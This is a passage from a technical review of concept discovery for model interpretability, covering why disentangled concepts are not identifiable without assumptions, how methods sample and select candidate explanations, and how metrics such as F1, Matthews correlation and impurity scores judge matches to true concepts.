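Some methods look for concepts in the inputs alone. They try to learn a "disentangled" representation, which has a separate number for each underlying property, such as a shape's size or rotation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the methods and the data.

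A simple case shows why. Suppose that two independent properties, u and v, determine every image, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Now define two new properties:

p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2

The new properties, p and q, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Because u and v can be recovered from p and q, a process that starts from p and q can produce exactly the same collection of images. A method that uses only the images therefore has no basis for choosing u and v over p and q, even though p and q are each a mixture of u and v.

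The theorem holds more generally for any two or more independent, continuous properties, whether or not they follow a bell curve. There are always infinitely many such replacements in which every new property depends on every old one. Something similar can happen with yes-or-no concepts. If we toss two fair coins and replace the second result with whether the two coins match, the new pair also behaves exactly like two independent fair coins.

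Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They tested six methods on seven image datasets, training more than 12,000 models. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without using the true properties. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version with over 14,000 models, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

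If researchers running a recovery test choose a method's settings by checking its results against the true concepts, they use information they would not have with real data. A single successful run is weak evidence, because another random start may produce a different mixture of the concepts.

### Assumptions that leave one answer

Some assumptions rule out the false mixtures. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask when a method is guaranteed to find the true concepts in a trained network's activations. They call the concepts "identifiable" if the method must recover them exactly, except for their order and scale. All their results assume that the activations are weighted sums of the true concept values and that no concept is lost in the sums.

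| Method | What it looks for | What must be true of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Perpendicular directions with uncorrelated values | Uncorrelated, with unequal spreads, and stored in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Directions with independent values | Independent, with at most one following a bell curve |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Directions that respond to separate sets of pixels | Each concept affects different pixels |
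| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Directions whose responses to pixels are perpendicular | Effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative strengths vary between images |

The conditions for PCA and ICA exclude cases like u and v. If two uncorrelated concepts have equal spreads, every pair of perpendicular directions gives uncorrelated values, so PCA cannot identify the true pair. ICA works with equal spreads, but it fails when two concepts follow bell curves, because mixtures of them can also be independent.

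DMA and IMA allow the concepts to be correlated, and rely instead on how the concepts affect the image. In a picture of a bird, a small change to the wings alters different pixels from a small change to the head. IMA allows two concepts to affect the same pixels if their effects, treated as lists of numbers, are perpendicular. IMA also needs an extra condition, because without it some concepts remain interchangeable. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky", which could equally be divided into "upper sky" and "lower sky".

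Both methods also require the network to ignore every change in the image that the concepts can't produce. For example, a network that uses the background would violate this condition unless the background is one of the concepts.

Leemann and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial datasets. In the first, three bars change shade and a fourth moves up and down, so each concept affects its own pixels, but the relative strengths of these effects never vary. In the second, a single bar changes color, width and position, so the concepts share pixels. As predicted, only DMA recovered the concepts perfectly in the first dataset, and only IMA did so in the second.

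The guarantees were less helpful for networks that Leemann and colleagues had to train. They trained a classifier on drawings of solid shapes and measured recovery on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction found predicts exactly one true concept and vice versa. With independent concepts, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. With moderately correlated floor and background colors, ICA scored 0.31 and DMA 0.39. No method came close to 1, and the best method depended on whether the concepts were correlated, which researchers usually don't know before finding them. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet their conditions exactly.

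The assumption that concepts are independent is especially doubtful when those concepts explain a label. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* that such concepts are often correlated because they depend on the class. For example, the letter E has a middle and a bottom stroke, so the two strokes will often appear together in a collection with many Es. Tran and colleagues therefore estimate from the data how often concepts occur together instead of assuming independence.

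### Adding information

Researchers can also narrow the choice by giving a method more information, most directly by providing concept labels. Marconato and colleagues (2023) proved that if the labels cover every concept in every possible combination, only the intended table remains. Such complete labels are usually too expensive to collect, and in practice the labels may be poor. In a task based on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts such as red lights and obstacles, their model had an F1 score of 0.71 for the car's actions but only 0.39 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 0.61 and lowered the action score to 0.68. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

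Even perfect concept labels don't guarantee that a model learns the right final rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to judge whether the sum of two digits was odd, but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit this data by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second value from the first. For the missing pairs, this gives −1 instead of 1. Without extra information, the model scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing pairs. With labels for every concept, its score on the missing pairs rose to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the final step on true concepts paired with the correct answers.

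Another approach is to train the model on several tasks that use the same concepts, since a wrong reading then has to work for all of them. Marconato and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a few pairs of digits. Models that learned only to add had concept scores near zero, models that learned only to multiply scored between 0.38 and 0.78, and models that learned both scored at least 0.98. Learning both works so well because the sum and product of two numbers together determine both numbers, except for their order. The images of 15 shapes with 15 different labels work in a similar way. This approach can't be used on a hospital dataset with a single outcome, and other outcomes that depend on the same concepts may be hard to find.

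Researchers can also require a model to reconstruct its input from its concepts, which should stop it from merging different combinations. This would be enough for the two-bit XOR task, where only four of the 16 tables keep all the combinations separate, and those four are harmless because they only reorder or negate the bits. With three bits, 65,536 tables preserve the label. Of these, 576 keep all eight combinations separate, but only 24 of the 576 are harmless. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, reconstruction alone left the concept scores near zero. Bortolotti and colleagues also found no benefit from reconstruction in the odd-or-even task.

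Sparsity, or a preference for few concepts, removes unnecessary concepts, such as a fourth line in the hexagon data, but it can't choose between different sets of three lines. It can also favor the wrong answer, since "odd" and "even" are simpler than ten digits. In the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that models tended to merge digits this way without any explicit pressure to be simple. A preference for few concepts is therefore useful only if the true explanation is also the simplest one that predicts the label.

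All these measures make a single answer more likely, but proving that there is only one requires stronger conditions. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a task has no shortcuts at all if it has none that assign each input one definite set of concepts. This also rules out shortcuts that spread probability over several sets. Every model that fits the data perfectly must then have the right concepts and the right rule, though it may order or code the concepts differently. The theorem requires that the true concepts can be read unambiguously from the input and that they determine the label. It also requires that the model's final step, from concepts to label, gains nothing from spreading probability over concepts that lead to different labels. Researchers who build their own data can meet the conditions on the data, and for small tasks they can count the shortcuts before training a model.

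### Whether to accept every valid answer

If several explanations fit the data equally well, a test that accepts only one of them partly measures luck. In the hexagon data, a method that finds the three halving lines is correct, even if the researchers had the three alternate clusters in mind. Brown and colleagues therefore give credit for every valid combination. They want people to choose among the explanations, so a list with more of them is more useful.

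Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that shortcuts do no harm when the only goal is to make accurate predictions that obey the rules.

But people often want to reuse the concepts for another task, and then it matters which explanation the model has learned. The overview describes a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If the model classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. But if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then also ignore pedestrians. Even in the original car, the explanation "there is a red light" would be false whenever the car stops for a pedestrian.

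In concept discovery, it is harder to tell a valid alternative from an error, because concepts have no names until someone looks at them. A detector that responds to both pedestrians and red lights is wrong if it is named "red light" but accurate if it is named "reason to stop". However, "reason to stop" explains almost nothing. A test that accepted every set of concepts that predicts the label would accept it, and would also accept the single concept "two or more vital signs are abnormal" for the hospital alarm.

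The fairest solution is probably to accept every valid answer within limits that the researchers set in advance, such as three straight lines and a weighted sum. The test must then include a complete list of those answers, which is practical only for small problems. Even for six clusters and 15 lines, the published total of valid answers is doubtful.

A person may still have good reasons to prefer one valid explanation to another. Tran and colleagues build such preferences into their model's training, which requires users to know beforehand what they want. Brown and colleagues ask users to choose afterward, so their method has to produce several explanations that differ enough to be worth comparing.

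## How a method produces a short list of candidate explanations

To produce their list, Brown and colleagues first draw a large pool of bottleneck models that fit the data, then choose M that differ from one another.

### Drawing the pool

The models in the pool are samples from the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights of the two logistic regressions. Weights have a high posterior probability if they fit the labels well and agree with the researchers' prior assumptions, such as that very large weights are unlikely. Each sample is a complete model, with its own concepts and rule for combining them.

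Brown and colleagues draw the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) compares this method to a ball rolling in a frictionless bowl that is deepest where the posterior is highest. The ball starts at the current weights. The method pushes it in a random direction, follows it for a few small steps, and accepts or rejects the point it reaches as the next sample.

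The researchers collected 1,000 samples for the hexagon data and 100 for the patient data, each over ten restarts, with a warm-up of 1,000 steps. They then dropped every model whose label accuracy was below a threshold that the paper does not specify. In the hexagon data, a model that gets one whole cluster wrong is still 83% accurate, so only a threshold above that removes it.

The samples from any one restart were probably very similar, because the ball took only three steps of size 0.001 between samples. With pushes of the usual size, each push moves a weight by about 0.003, and 1,000 pushes in random directions typically add up to only about 0.1. The slope of the bowl also moves the weights, but mostly toward the nearest good fit. Mukherjee and Vats warn that too few steps turn the method into a slow random walk, and Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) note in *Sampling the Funnel*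 that short paths leave successive samples strongly correlated.

Longer paths might not have helped much, because the models between the explanations fit badly. To turn one hexagon line into another, the sampler has to move it through a cluster, which makes the model misclassify many of that cluster's points. According to *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012), the standard form of the method has as much difficulty crossing such regions as simpler samplers do.

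The number of restarts therefore probably matters more than the number of samples. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for neural networks in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*. In their example, a restart leads to one of three solutions with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. They prove that 1,274 restarts are enough to find all three with 99% probability, though a direct calculation gives only 56. Ten restarts would miss the rarest solution 43% of the time.

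Suppose each hexagon restart ends at one of the six explanations that work with exact 0s and 1s, and all six are equally likely. Ten restarts would then find about five of them on average, and would find all six only 27% of the time. The selection stage can't add an explanation that is missing from the pool, so a low score may be due to the sampling.

Training a model again from a different random start can also produce a similar model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten image models from different random starts. For photographs of bobcats and leopards, the models' concept predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the researchers trained ten models together and penalized similarity, the average fell to 0.16, and the models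 became slightly more accurate on both animals. These models learned from concept labels, so the experiment doesn't show that such a penalty would help discover unlabeled concepts.

### Measuring how far apart two proposals are

A proposal assigns a concept value between 0 and 1 to every data point. Brown and colleagues compare two proposals, a and b, using four measures.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
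| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aₙ − bₙ)² |
| Absolute distance | Σ\|aₙ − bₙ\| |
| Percent disagreement | Σ\|round(aₙ) − round(bₙ)\| |
| Cosine | (a · b) / (length of a × length of b) |

Percent disagreement is the number of points on which two proposals disagree after rounding, not a percentage. If all values are 0 or 1, it equals the absolute distance, and the Euclidean distance is its square root, so all three measures give the same ranking of proposals. The rankings can differ only when some values are uncertain. For example, 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same after rounding even though their absolute distance is 0.48, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full disagreement even though they are almost equal.

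### Greedy selection, step by step

Greedy selection starts with a random proposal. It then repeatedly adds the proposal that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen.

Here are five invented proposals for a single concept in the hexagon data. Each has one value per cluster, and the distance between two proposals is the number of clusters on which they differ.

| Proposal | Values for clusters 1 to 6 | Distance from A | Distance from the nearer of A and E |
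|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | start | – |
| B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 6 | – |

Suppose M is 3 and the random start is A. The proposal farthest from A is E, at a distance of 6, so E comes next. Of the other three, C is farthest from its nearest chosen neighbor, so the final list is A, E and C. The list leaves out B, which is almost a copy of A.

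But E is the exact negation of A. Both describe the same line, and the match rule counts them as the same concept, so this list of three contains only two different concepts. The same problem affects whole explanations. Three concepts can appear in six orders, and each can be negated or not, which gives 6 × 8 = 48 versions of one explanation. With the five concepts of the hospital alarm, there are 3,840. Brown and colleagues describe no step that puts the concepts into a common order and direction before measuring distances, so a list that looks diverse could contain several versions of the same explanation.

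A different problem with the cosine formula is that, as printed, it measures similarity, so it is highest for proposals that are alike. If the researchers used it unchanged in the greedy rule, the rule would add B right after A. This might explain why greedy selection with cosine did badly on the hexagon's full explanations, although it did as well as the other greedy versions on single concepts.

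Pietracaprina, Pucci and Zanon (2026), in *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification*, describe a guarantee for the greedy rule. For any true distance measure, the smallest distance between two chosen points is at least half the largest that any choice of M points could achieve. In the example above, the smallest distance is 3, the best possible. They also warn that the rule tends to choose outliers, which in a pool of concept models could be odd models that only just passed the accuracy threshold.

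The first proposal on a greedy list is a random model from the pool. If that model is correct, the minimum M is 1, and the diversity rule did not affect the result.

### Selection with K-means

The alternative is to divide the pool into M clusters with K-means. This method assigns each proposal to the cluster with the nearest mean, recalculates the means, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Brown and colleagues then offer the proposal closest to each mean. They use K-means only with Euclidean distance and cosine.

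K-means can fail when it puts proposals for two true concepts in the same group. Suppose it groups proposal A, which separates hexagon clusters 1 to 3 from the rest, with proposal D, which separates clusters 2 to 4. Their mean is 1 for clusters 2 and 3 and 0.5 for clusters 1 and 4. The proposal closest to this mean might be a line that cuts clusters 1 and 4 in half. Its F1 score against either true concept is 0.83, below the 0.9 threshold for a match.

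Every proposal in the pool comes from a model that passed the accuracy filter, so such a line would be in the pool only if the rest of its model made up for the error. Otherwise, K-means would return something close to A or D, but not both. Brown and colleagues suggest that cluster centers between two true concepts explain why greedy selection did slightly better overall, but did not test this.

### One concept at a time

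Brown and colleagues also offer single concepts instead of whole explanations. They split every model in the pool into its concepts and select M of these in the same way. An expert can then keep one good concept from a model whose other concepts make no sense.

The drawback is that concepts from different models may not form a valid explanation when combined. The hexagon's six explanations use nine different lines. There are 84 ways to choose three of these lines and only six are valid, so an expert who chose at random would have a 7% chance of getting a valid explanation.

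After the expert accepts a concept, the method can keep that concept fixed, sample the rest of the model again, and select a new list of proposals. The expert can repeat this until the model is accurate and understandable enough. In the hexagon, accepting one of the nine lines leaves two possible explanations, and accepting a second line from either explanation determines the third line.

In a recovery test, the researchers choose the accepted concept from the true ones, so the method starts with part of the answer. A high score then shows that the method can find the rest of the explanation when the accepted concept is correct. An expert working with real data may accept a plausible but wrong concept, and the method will build the rest of the explanation around it.

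### Proposals from a language model

Brown and colleagues' concepts come without names, but in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes concepts in words. Each concept in their method, BC-LLM, is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the patient smoke?", and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers.

The language model first describes each case in short phrases, which it uses to write a starting set of questions, often about five. BC-LLM then replaces the questions one at a time:

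1. It removes one question and randomly selects half of the data.
2. Using that half, it finds the phrases that best predict the label in addition to the remaining questions.
3. The language model turns these phrases into ten candidate questions and answers them for every case.
4. BC-LLM draws one candidate, favoring those that help to predict the labels in the other half of the data. It then uses that half again to decide whether the candidate replaces the old question.

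In a simpler version with only one candidate, BC-LLM always accepts the new question if the held-out labels are at least as probable with it as with the old one. If they are only a fifth as probable, it accepts the new question one time in five. Occasionally accepting a worse question lets the search move away from a set that no single replacement can improve.

Splitting the data is a compromise between showing the language model no data and showing it all of the data. A model that saw no data would suggest many irrelevant questions, and BC-LLM would reject most of them. If the model saw all the data and BC-LLM treated its suggestions as samples from the posterior, the acceptance formula would always give 1, so BC-LLM would accept even bad suggestions.

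### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 in the BC-LLM paper shows that, with enough data, almost all the sets of concepts the sampler draws in the long run are among the best-fitting ones. This holds even if the language model's suggestions are poor or inconsistent with one another.

The theorem allows for more than one best-fitting set, but the proof assumes that these sets all contain the same concepts and differ only in order. Even without that assumption, a sampler could satisfy the theorem by staying at one of several equally good sets forever. The proof also requires the language model to have some minimum chance of suggesting a missing concept that would improve the set, so it doesn't cover true concepts that the model would never suggest.

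When several different sets of lines fit equally well, as in the hexagon, a sampler can get stuck on one of them. No two of the six explanations share more than one line, so a sampler that replaces one line at a time has to pass through a set that leaves at least one gap between clusters without a line. The model can then do no better than guess on the 400 points on either side of that gap, about 200 of which are in the held-out half. This makes the held-out labels about 2²⁰⁰ times less probable, so the sampler would practically never accept the change. It would need restarts to find the other explanations, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does.

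The sets of questions that BC-LLM returns are also closely related, because each set differs from the one before it by at most one question. In their experiments, Feng, Kothari and colleagues made about five passes through the questions and kept the last 20 sets. They recommend about ten passes when the aim is to find out which concepts are uncertain.

The example prompt instructs the language model to avoid questions whose answers it estimates would match those to an existing question in over 95% of cases. This reduces near-duplicates within a set but can also exclude true concepts. If two unrelated symptoms each occur in 2% of patients, the answers to questions about them match 96% of the time, because both are usually "no".

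### Proposing whole rules

In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), Zhang, Lian and Li have a language model revise several complete rules in parallel, each written in plain language, instead of replacing concepts one at a time. The simpler version of their method accepts or rejects each revision based on how well it predicts a small batch of cases. It leaves out two terms of the standard acceptance formula because the researchers can't compute them, so it samples from the posterior only approximately. They also note that rules can get stuck once they are fairly accurate, since few revisions improve them further.

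The second version of the method regularly replaces weak rules with copies of strong ones, and the language model then alters the copies. For classification, the weights that determine which rules to copy depend on the 40 most recent cases. By the end of training, one extra error on those cases divides a rule's weight by 19. An explanation that fits almost as well as the best one is therefore likely to disappear from the list.

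## Deciding whether a proposed concept matches a true one

The number of concepts a method is counted as finding depends on the rule for matching proposed concepts to true ones. Brown and colleagues require a match to have an F1 score of at least 0.9. Within a proposed explanation, each proposed concept must also match a different true concept or its negation.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A score of 0.9 allows about 22 errors for every 100 true positives. Equivalently, both concepts must be 1 in at least 9/11, or 82%, of the cases where either is 1. True negatives don't appear in the formula, which is useful for rare concepts but a problem for common ones.

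### A concept that is always 1

A proposal that is 1 for every case has perfect recall, and its precision equals the true concept's prevalence, p. Its F1 score is therefore 2p/(1 + p). If a match requires an F1 of at least 0.9, this proposal matches any concept present in at least 9/11 (about 82%) of cases, even though it contains no information. If matching a concept's negation also counts, it matches any concept present in 18% or fewer. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) similarly proves that a classifier that cannot tell cases apart gets its highest expected F1 by predicting 1 for all of them.

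Six of the 15 hexagon lines cut off a single cluster, which leaves five-sixths of the points on the other side. A constant scores 10/11, or 0.909, against the negation of such a concept, which is enough to count as a match. Three constants would therefore match the lines that cut off clusters 2, 4 and 6, and those lines together are a valid explanation. But a model with three constants predicts the same label for every point and is right half the time, so the accuracy filter should remove it.

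A model with only one constant concept might pass the filter. Suppose two of the model's lines correctly cut off clusters 4 and 6, and its third concept is always 1. All three concepts match, and the model gets only cluster 2 wrong, so a lenient filter could keep it. The test would then count this as a complete explanation, although one of the three lines is missing.

A stricter filter would still miss a concept that is constant only after rounding, because the final step can use differences in the concept's probability to classify every point correctly. But a person who reads the concept as "present" or "absent" would see "present" for every point.

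Brown and colleagues' rule for single concepts doesn't require a different proposal for each match, and it doesn't mention negations. A proposed concept that is always 1 could therefore count as finding six of the 15 true concepts, those defined by a line separating one cluster from the rest, if the researchers coded the larger side of each line as 1. If they coded the smaller side as 1, the proposal's F1 would be 0.29 and it would match none of the six. The paper doesn't specify which side was coded as 1.

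### Scores that give a constant no credit

Several other scores would expose the constant. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true 1s that a proposal gets right and the share of true 0s that it gets right. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1 to 1. For a constant, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Researchers can also keep F1 and rescale it so that a constant scores 0 and a perfect match still scores 1.

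Here is how these scores would rate two proposals for the concept "not in cluster 1": one that always outputs 1, and one that uses a misplaced line that cuts off only half of cluster 1.

| Score | Always 1 | Cuts off half the cluster | Correct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| F1, rescaled | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |

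The badly placed line passes the F1 rule easily. But if the model reverses the coding, so that the concept is 1 only for the half-cluster, the same line has an F1 of 0.67 against "in cluster 1" and fails. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* notes that F1 depends on which class counts as positive. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, notes that the Matthews correlation does not have this problem. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when a classifier does well on true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

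Balanced accuracy can be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present in one case out of 1,000, and a proposal marks all of those cases plus an equal number of others. Half of the cases it marks lack the concept, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1 is 0.67 and its Matthews correlation is 0.71.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for this kind of fault. They took concepts that described a network's units well and randomly changed half of the 1s to 0s, or added false 1s until there were twice as many 1s. A sound score should fall in both cases. F1 and correlation passed, but balanced accuracy often did not fall after false 1s were added. However, the simulated concepts were present in at most 49.9% of cases, so the simulations could not test for F1's fault with very common concepts.

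A second test used units whose true concepts were known, such as the output units of image classifiers. It scored every pairing of a unit with a concept using each metric, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.67 for recall alone. Part of correlation's advantage probably comes from using the units' exact activations, which F1 reduces to 0 or 1.

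An F1 of 0.9 also indicates a weaker match when the concept is more common. If the proposed and true concepts both have prevalence p, their Matthews correlation is (F1 − p)/(1 − p). An F1 of 0.9 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.89 when p is 10%, 0.80 when p is 50%, and 0.40 when p is five-sixths.

### Pairing several proposals with several concepts

With several proposals and several true concepts, researchers must also decide whether one proposal can count as a match for more than one concept. The table below gives the F1 scores of three proposals against a valid hexagon explanation, coded so that each true concept is 0 in one cluster and 1 in the other five.

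| Proposal | Not cluster 1 | Not cluster 3 | Not cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Not cluster 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not clusters 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

If each true concept gets its best match and repeats are allowed, the scores are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.91. All three concepts pass, two of them because their best match is the constant. If each proposal can be used only once, the highest total score comes from pairing the constant with "not cluster 5" and the third proposal with "not cluster 3". Only two concepts then pass, but the average score hardly changes, from 0.94 to 0.93.

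Assigning proposals one by one can give a worse result. If the constant is matched to "not cluster 3", which it fits equally well, the third proposal must be matched to "not cluster 5" at 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. A person could check all six assignments of three concepts by hand, and five concepts have only 120, but the number soon becomes unmanageable.

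The assignment with the highest total score does not always give the most matches. Suppose a match requires a score of at least 0.9. Proposal A scores 1.00 against the first true concept and 0.90 against the second, while proposal B scores 0.90 and 0.85. Pairing A with the first concept and B with the second totals 1.85 but gives only one match, while the other assignment totals 1.80 and gives two. *SEFORA* (2026), a framework for evaluating feedback on student essays, has a version that applies the threshold first and then finds the largest number of pairs. Brown and colleagues' rule requires the same approach, because an explanation counts if any one-to-one assignment has all its scores at 0.9 or above.

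Papers don't use the terms consistently. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call the basic rule in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* "one-to-one", but it lets the same unit match several concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses Hungarian assignment to compare directions but allows repeated matches when it computes F1.

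### Split, merged and negated concepts

Proposals that are wrong in different ways can fall on the same side of a single threshold. Suppose that 10% of patients have fever and 10% have low oxygen, independently of each other. The table shows how six proposals would score against fever. Each F1 score is the higher of the scores against "fever" and "no fever", following Brown and colleagues' rule for explanations.

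| Proposal | F1 | F1 with 0 and 1 swapped | Correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fever (60% of fevers) | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| High fever (the other 40%) | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Fever or low oxygen | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Near-synonym that misses a fifth of fevers | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| No fever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, only the exact negation and the useless constant pass. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change what the concepts can express, but afterward everything except the constant passes. Accepting negations is harmless in itself, but F1 favors common concepts so strongly that the coding can affect the result more than the quality of the proposal does. Correlation ranks the proposals sensibly, though where to put the threshold is still open to debate.

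The first two rows describe a split concept. Mild and high fever together cover "fever", but neither matches it alone. One-to-one assignment gives credit for at most one of them. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) similarly objects that when two predictions are equally close to the true label, the Hungarian algorithm has to discard one of them.

Klotz and colleagues get around this by matching a true concept with a group of units. They study sparse autoencoders trained on the representations of image models, which often divide one concept among several units. Their procedure works as follows:

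1. Find the unit that best matches the images containing the true concept. The recommended score for this step, F0.5, gives more weight to precision than to recall, because later units can fill the gaps.
2. Remove the images that this unit already covers.
3. Find the unit that best matches the remaining images, and add it to the group.
4. Stop when another unit no longer improves the F1 of the group as a whole, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

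A group counts as active if any of its units is active, so grouping the units for mild and high fever would give a score of 1.00. But a large enough group can fit a concept by chance. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They suggest that the autoencoder has not properly learned an attribute that needs that many.

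"Fever or low oxygen" merges two concepts. If two independent concepts have the same prevalence p, their merger scores 2/(3 − p) against each, so it passes the 0.9 threshold only when p is at least 78%. If the threshold were lower and one proposed concept could match several true ones, the merger would count as finding both. This is sometimes fair. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a unit for "yellow" that helps to represent "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". They regard such sharing as a natural way to build concepts from parts, but a strict one-to-one rule would forbid it.

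### Impurity scores

Rounding a concept to 0 or 1 hides any extra information in its exact value. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, propose two scores that measure this information.

The oracle impurity score compares two tables of how well concepts can be predicted. In the first, the entry for learned concept i and true concept j is the AUC of a small neural network trained to predict j from the value of i alone. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random case with the concept above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second table gives the AUCs for predicting the true concepts from one another, since true concepts can be related. Fever, for example, may help to predict a fast heart rate. The score is 2/k times the square root of the sum of squared differences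 between the two tables, where k is the number of concepts. A score of 0 means that each learned concept predicts the true concepts exactly as well as its true counterpart does.

Negating a concept does not lower its AUC here, because the small network can reverse the negation. A merged concept is easy to detect because it also predicts the other concept it contains. For example, "fever or low oxygen" predicts low oxygen with an AUC of 0.95, whereas fever itself would give 0.5. A split concept predicts the full concept less accurately, so mild fever predicts fever with an AUC of only 0.8.

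The impurity score can't replace the assignment step, because it takes the pairing of learned and true concepts as given. A model that learns two independent concepts perfectly but lists them in the wrong order gets a 1, the worst possible score.

The second measure, the niche impurity score, detects information spread across several learned concepts. For each true concept, the researchers remove every learned concept whose correlation with it exceeds a cutoff. They then use AUC to measure how well a network can predict the true concept from the rest, and average the AUC over all true concepts and cutoffs from 0 to 1.

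To check both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two sets of values for the same five concepts. In the clean set, concepts had random values between 0.95 and 1 when present and between 0 and 0.05 when absent. In the impure set, the researchers divided each range into 16 narrow bands and used the band to record which of the other four concepts were present. The two sets are identical after rounding, and both would have an F1 of 1. The oracle score rose from 4.7% for the clean set to 22.6% for the impure one, and the niche score rose from 66% to 72%. Four older measures of disentanglement changed by less than half a percentage point.

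The oracle score probably still understates the problem, because a network that decoded the bands perfectly would have given a score of about 75%. The small networks seem to have recovered only part of the hidden information, so a low impurity score may mean that the information is absent or just hard to extract.

Impurity can also affect whether correcting a model's concepts improves its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models with similar concept and label accuracy. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made one model more accurate and made the other, which had much higher impurity scores, less accurate.

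### Concepts written in words

Methods that use language models propose concepts as phrases or questions, so researchers can compare the wording, the answers or both. Feng, Kothari and colleagues compare answers. In one experiment, they chose five true concepts, such as whether a patient's notes mention smoking, and used them to generate the labels. A learned question counted as a match if the absolute correlation between its answers and those to a true question was above 0.5. They then checked by hand that the questions in every matching pair were closely related.

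This rule accepts rephrasings, opposites and overlapping questions, such as one about smoking history in place of one about current smoking. It is much looser than Brown and colleagues' rule. If two concepts each have a prevalence of 30%, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.65. Both halves of the split fever concept would pass, and "fever or low oxygen" would pass as a match for either fever or low oxygen. The example prompt makes such mergers less likely by forbidding questions that join two different concepts with "or". The hand check can catch false matches but not true matches that the correlation missed.

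*Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) compares descriptions by both the texts they fit and their wording. It pairs learned descriptions with true ones using the Hungarian algorithm, weighting each pair by the number of texts that both descriptions fit. This favors broad descriptions, since one that fits every text has the largest possible overlap with every true description. For each pair, the paper reports the F1 score and a GPT-4 rating of how close the meanings are, with 1 for similar, 0.5 for related and 0 for irrelevant.

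*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) gives a language model a similar choice of "yes", "related" or "no". One example in its prompt pairs "German" with "Deutsch". A language model can recognize such synonyms without any data, but it can't determine how often two differently worded concepts agree in practice. "Above 38 °C" and "above 39 °C" sound almost the same, yet the second might leave out most patients with a fever.

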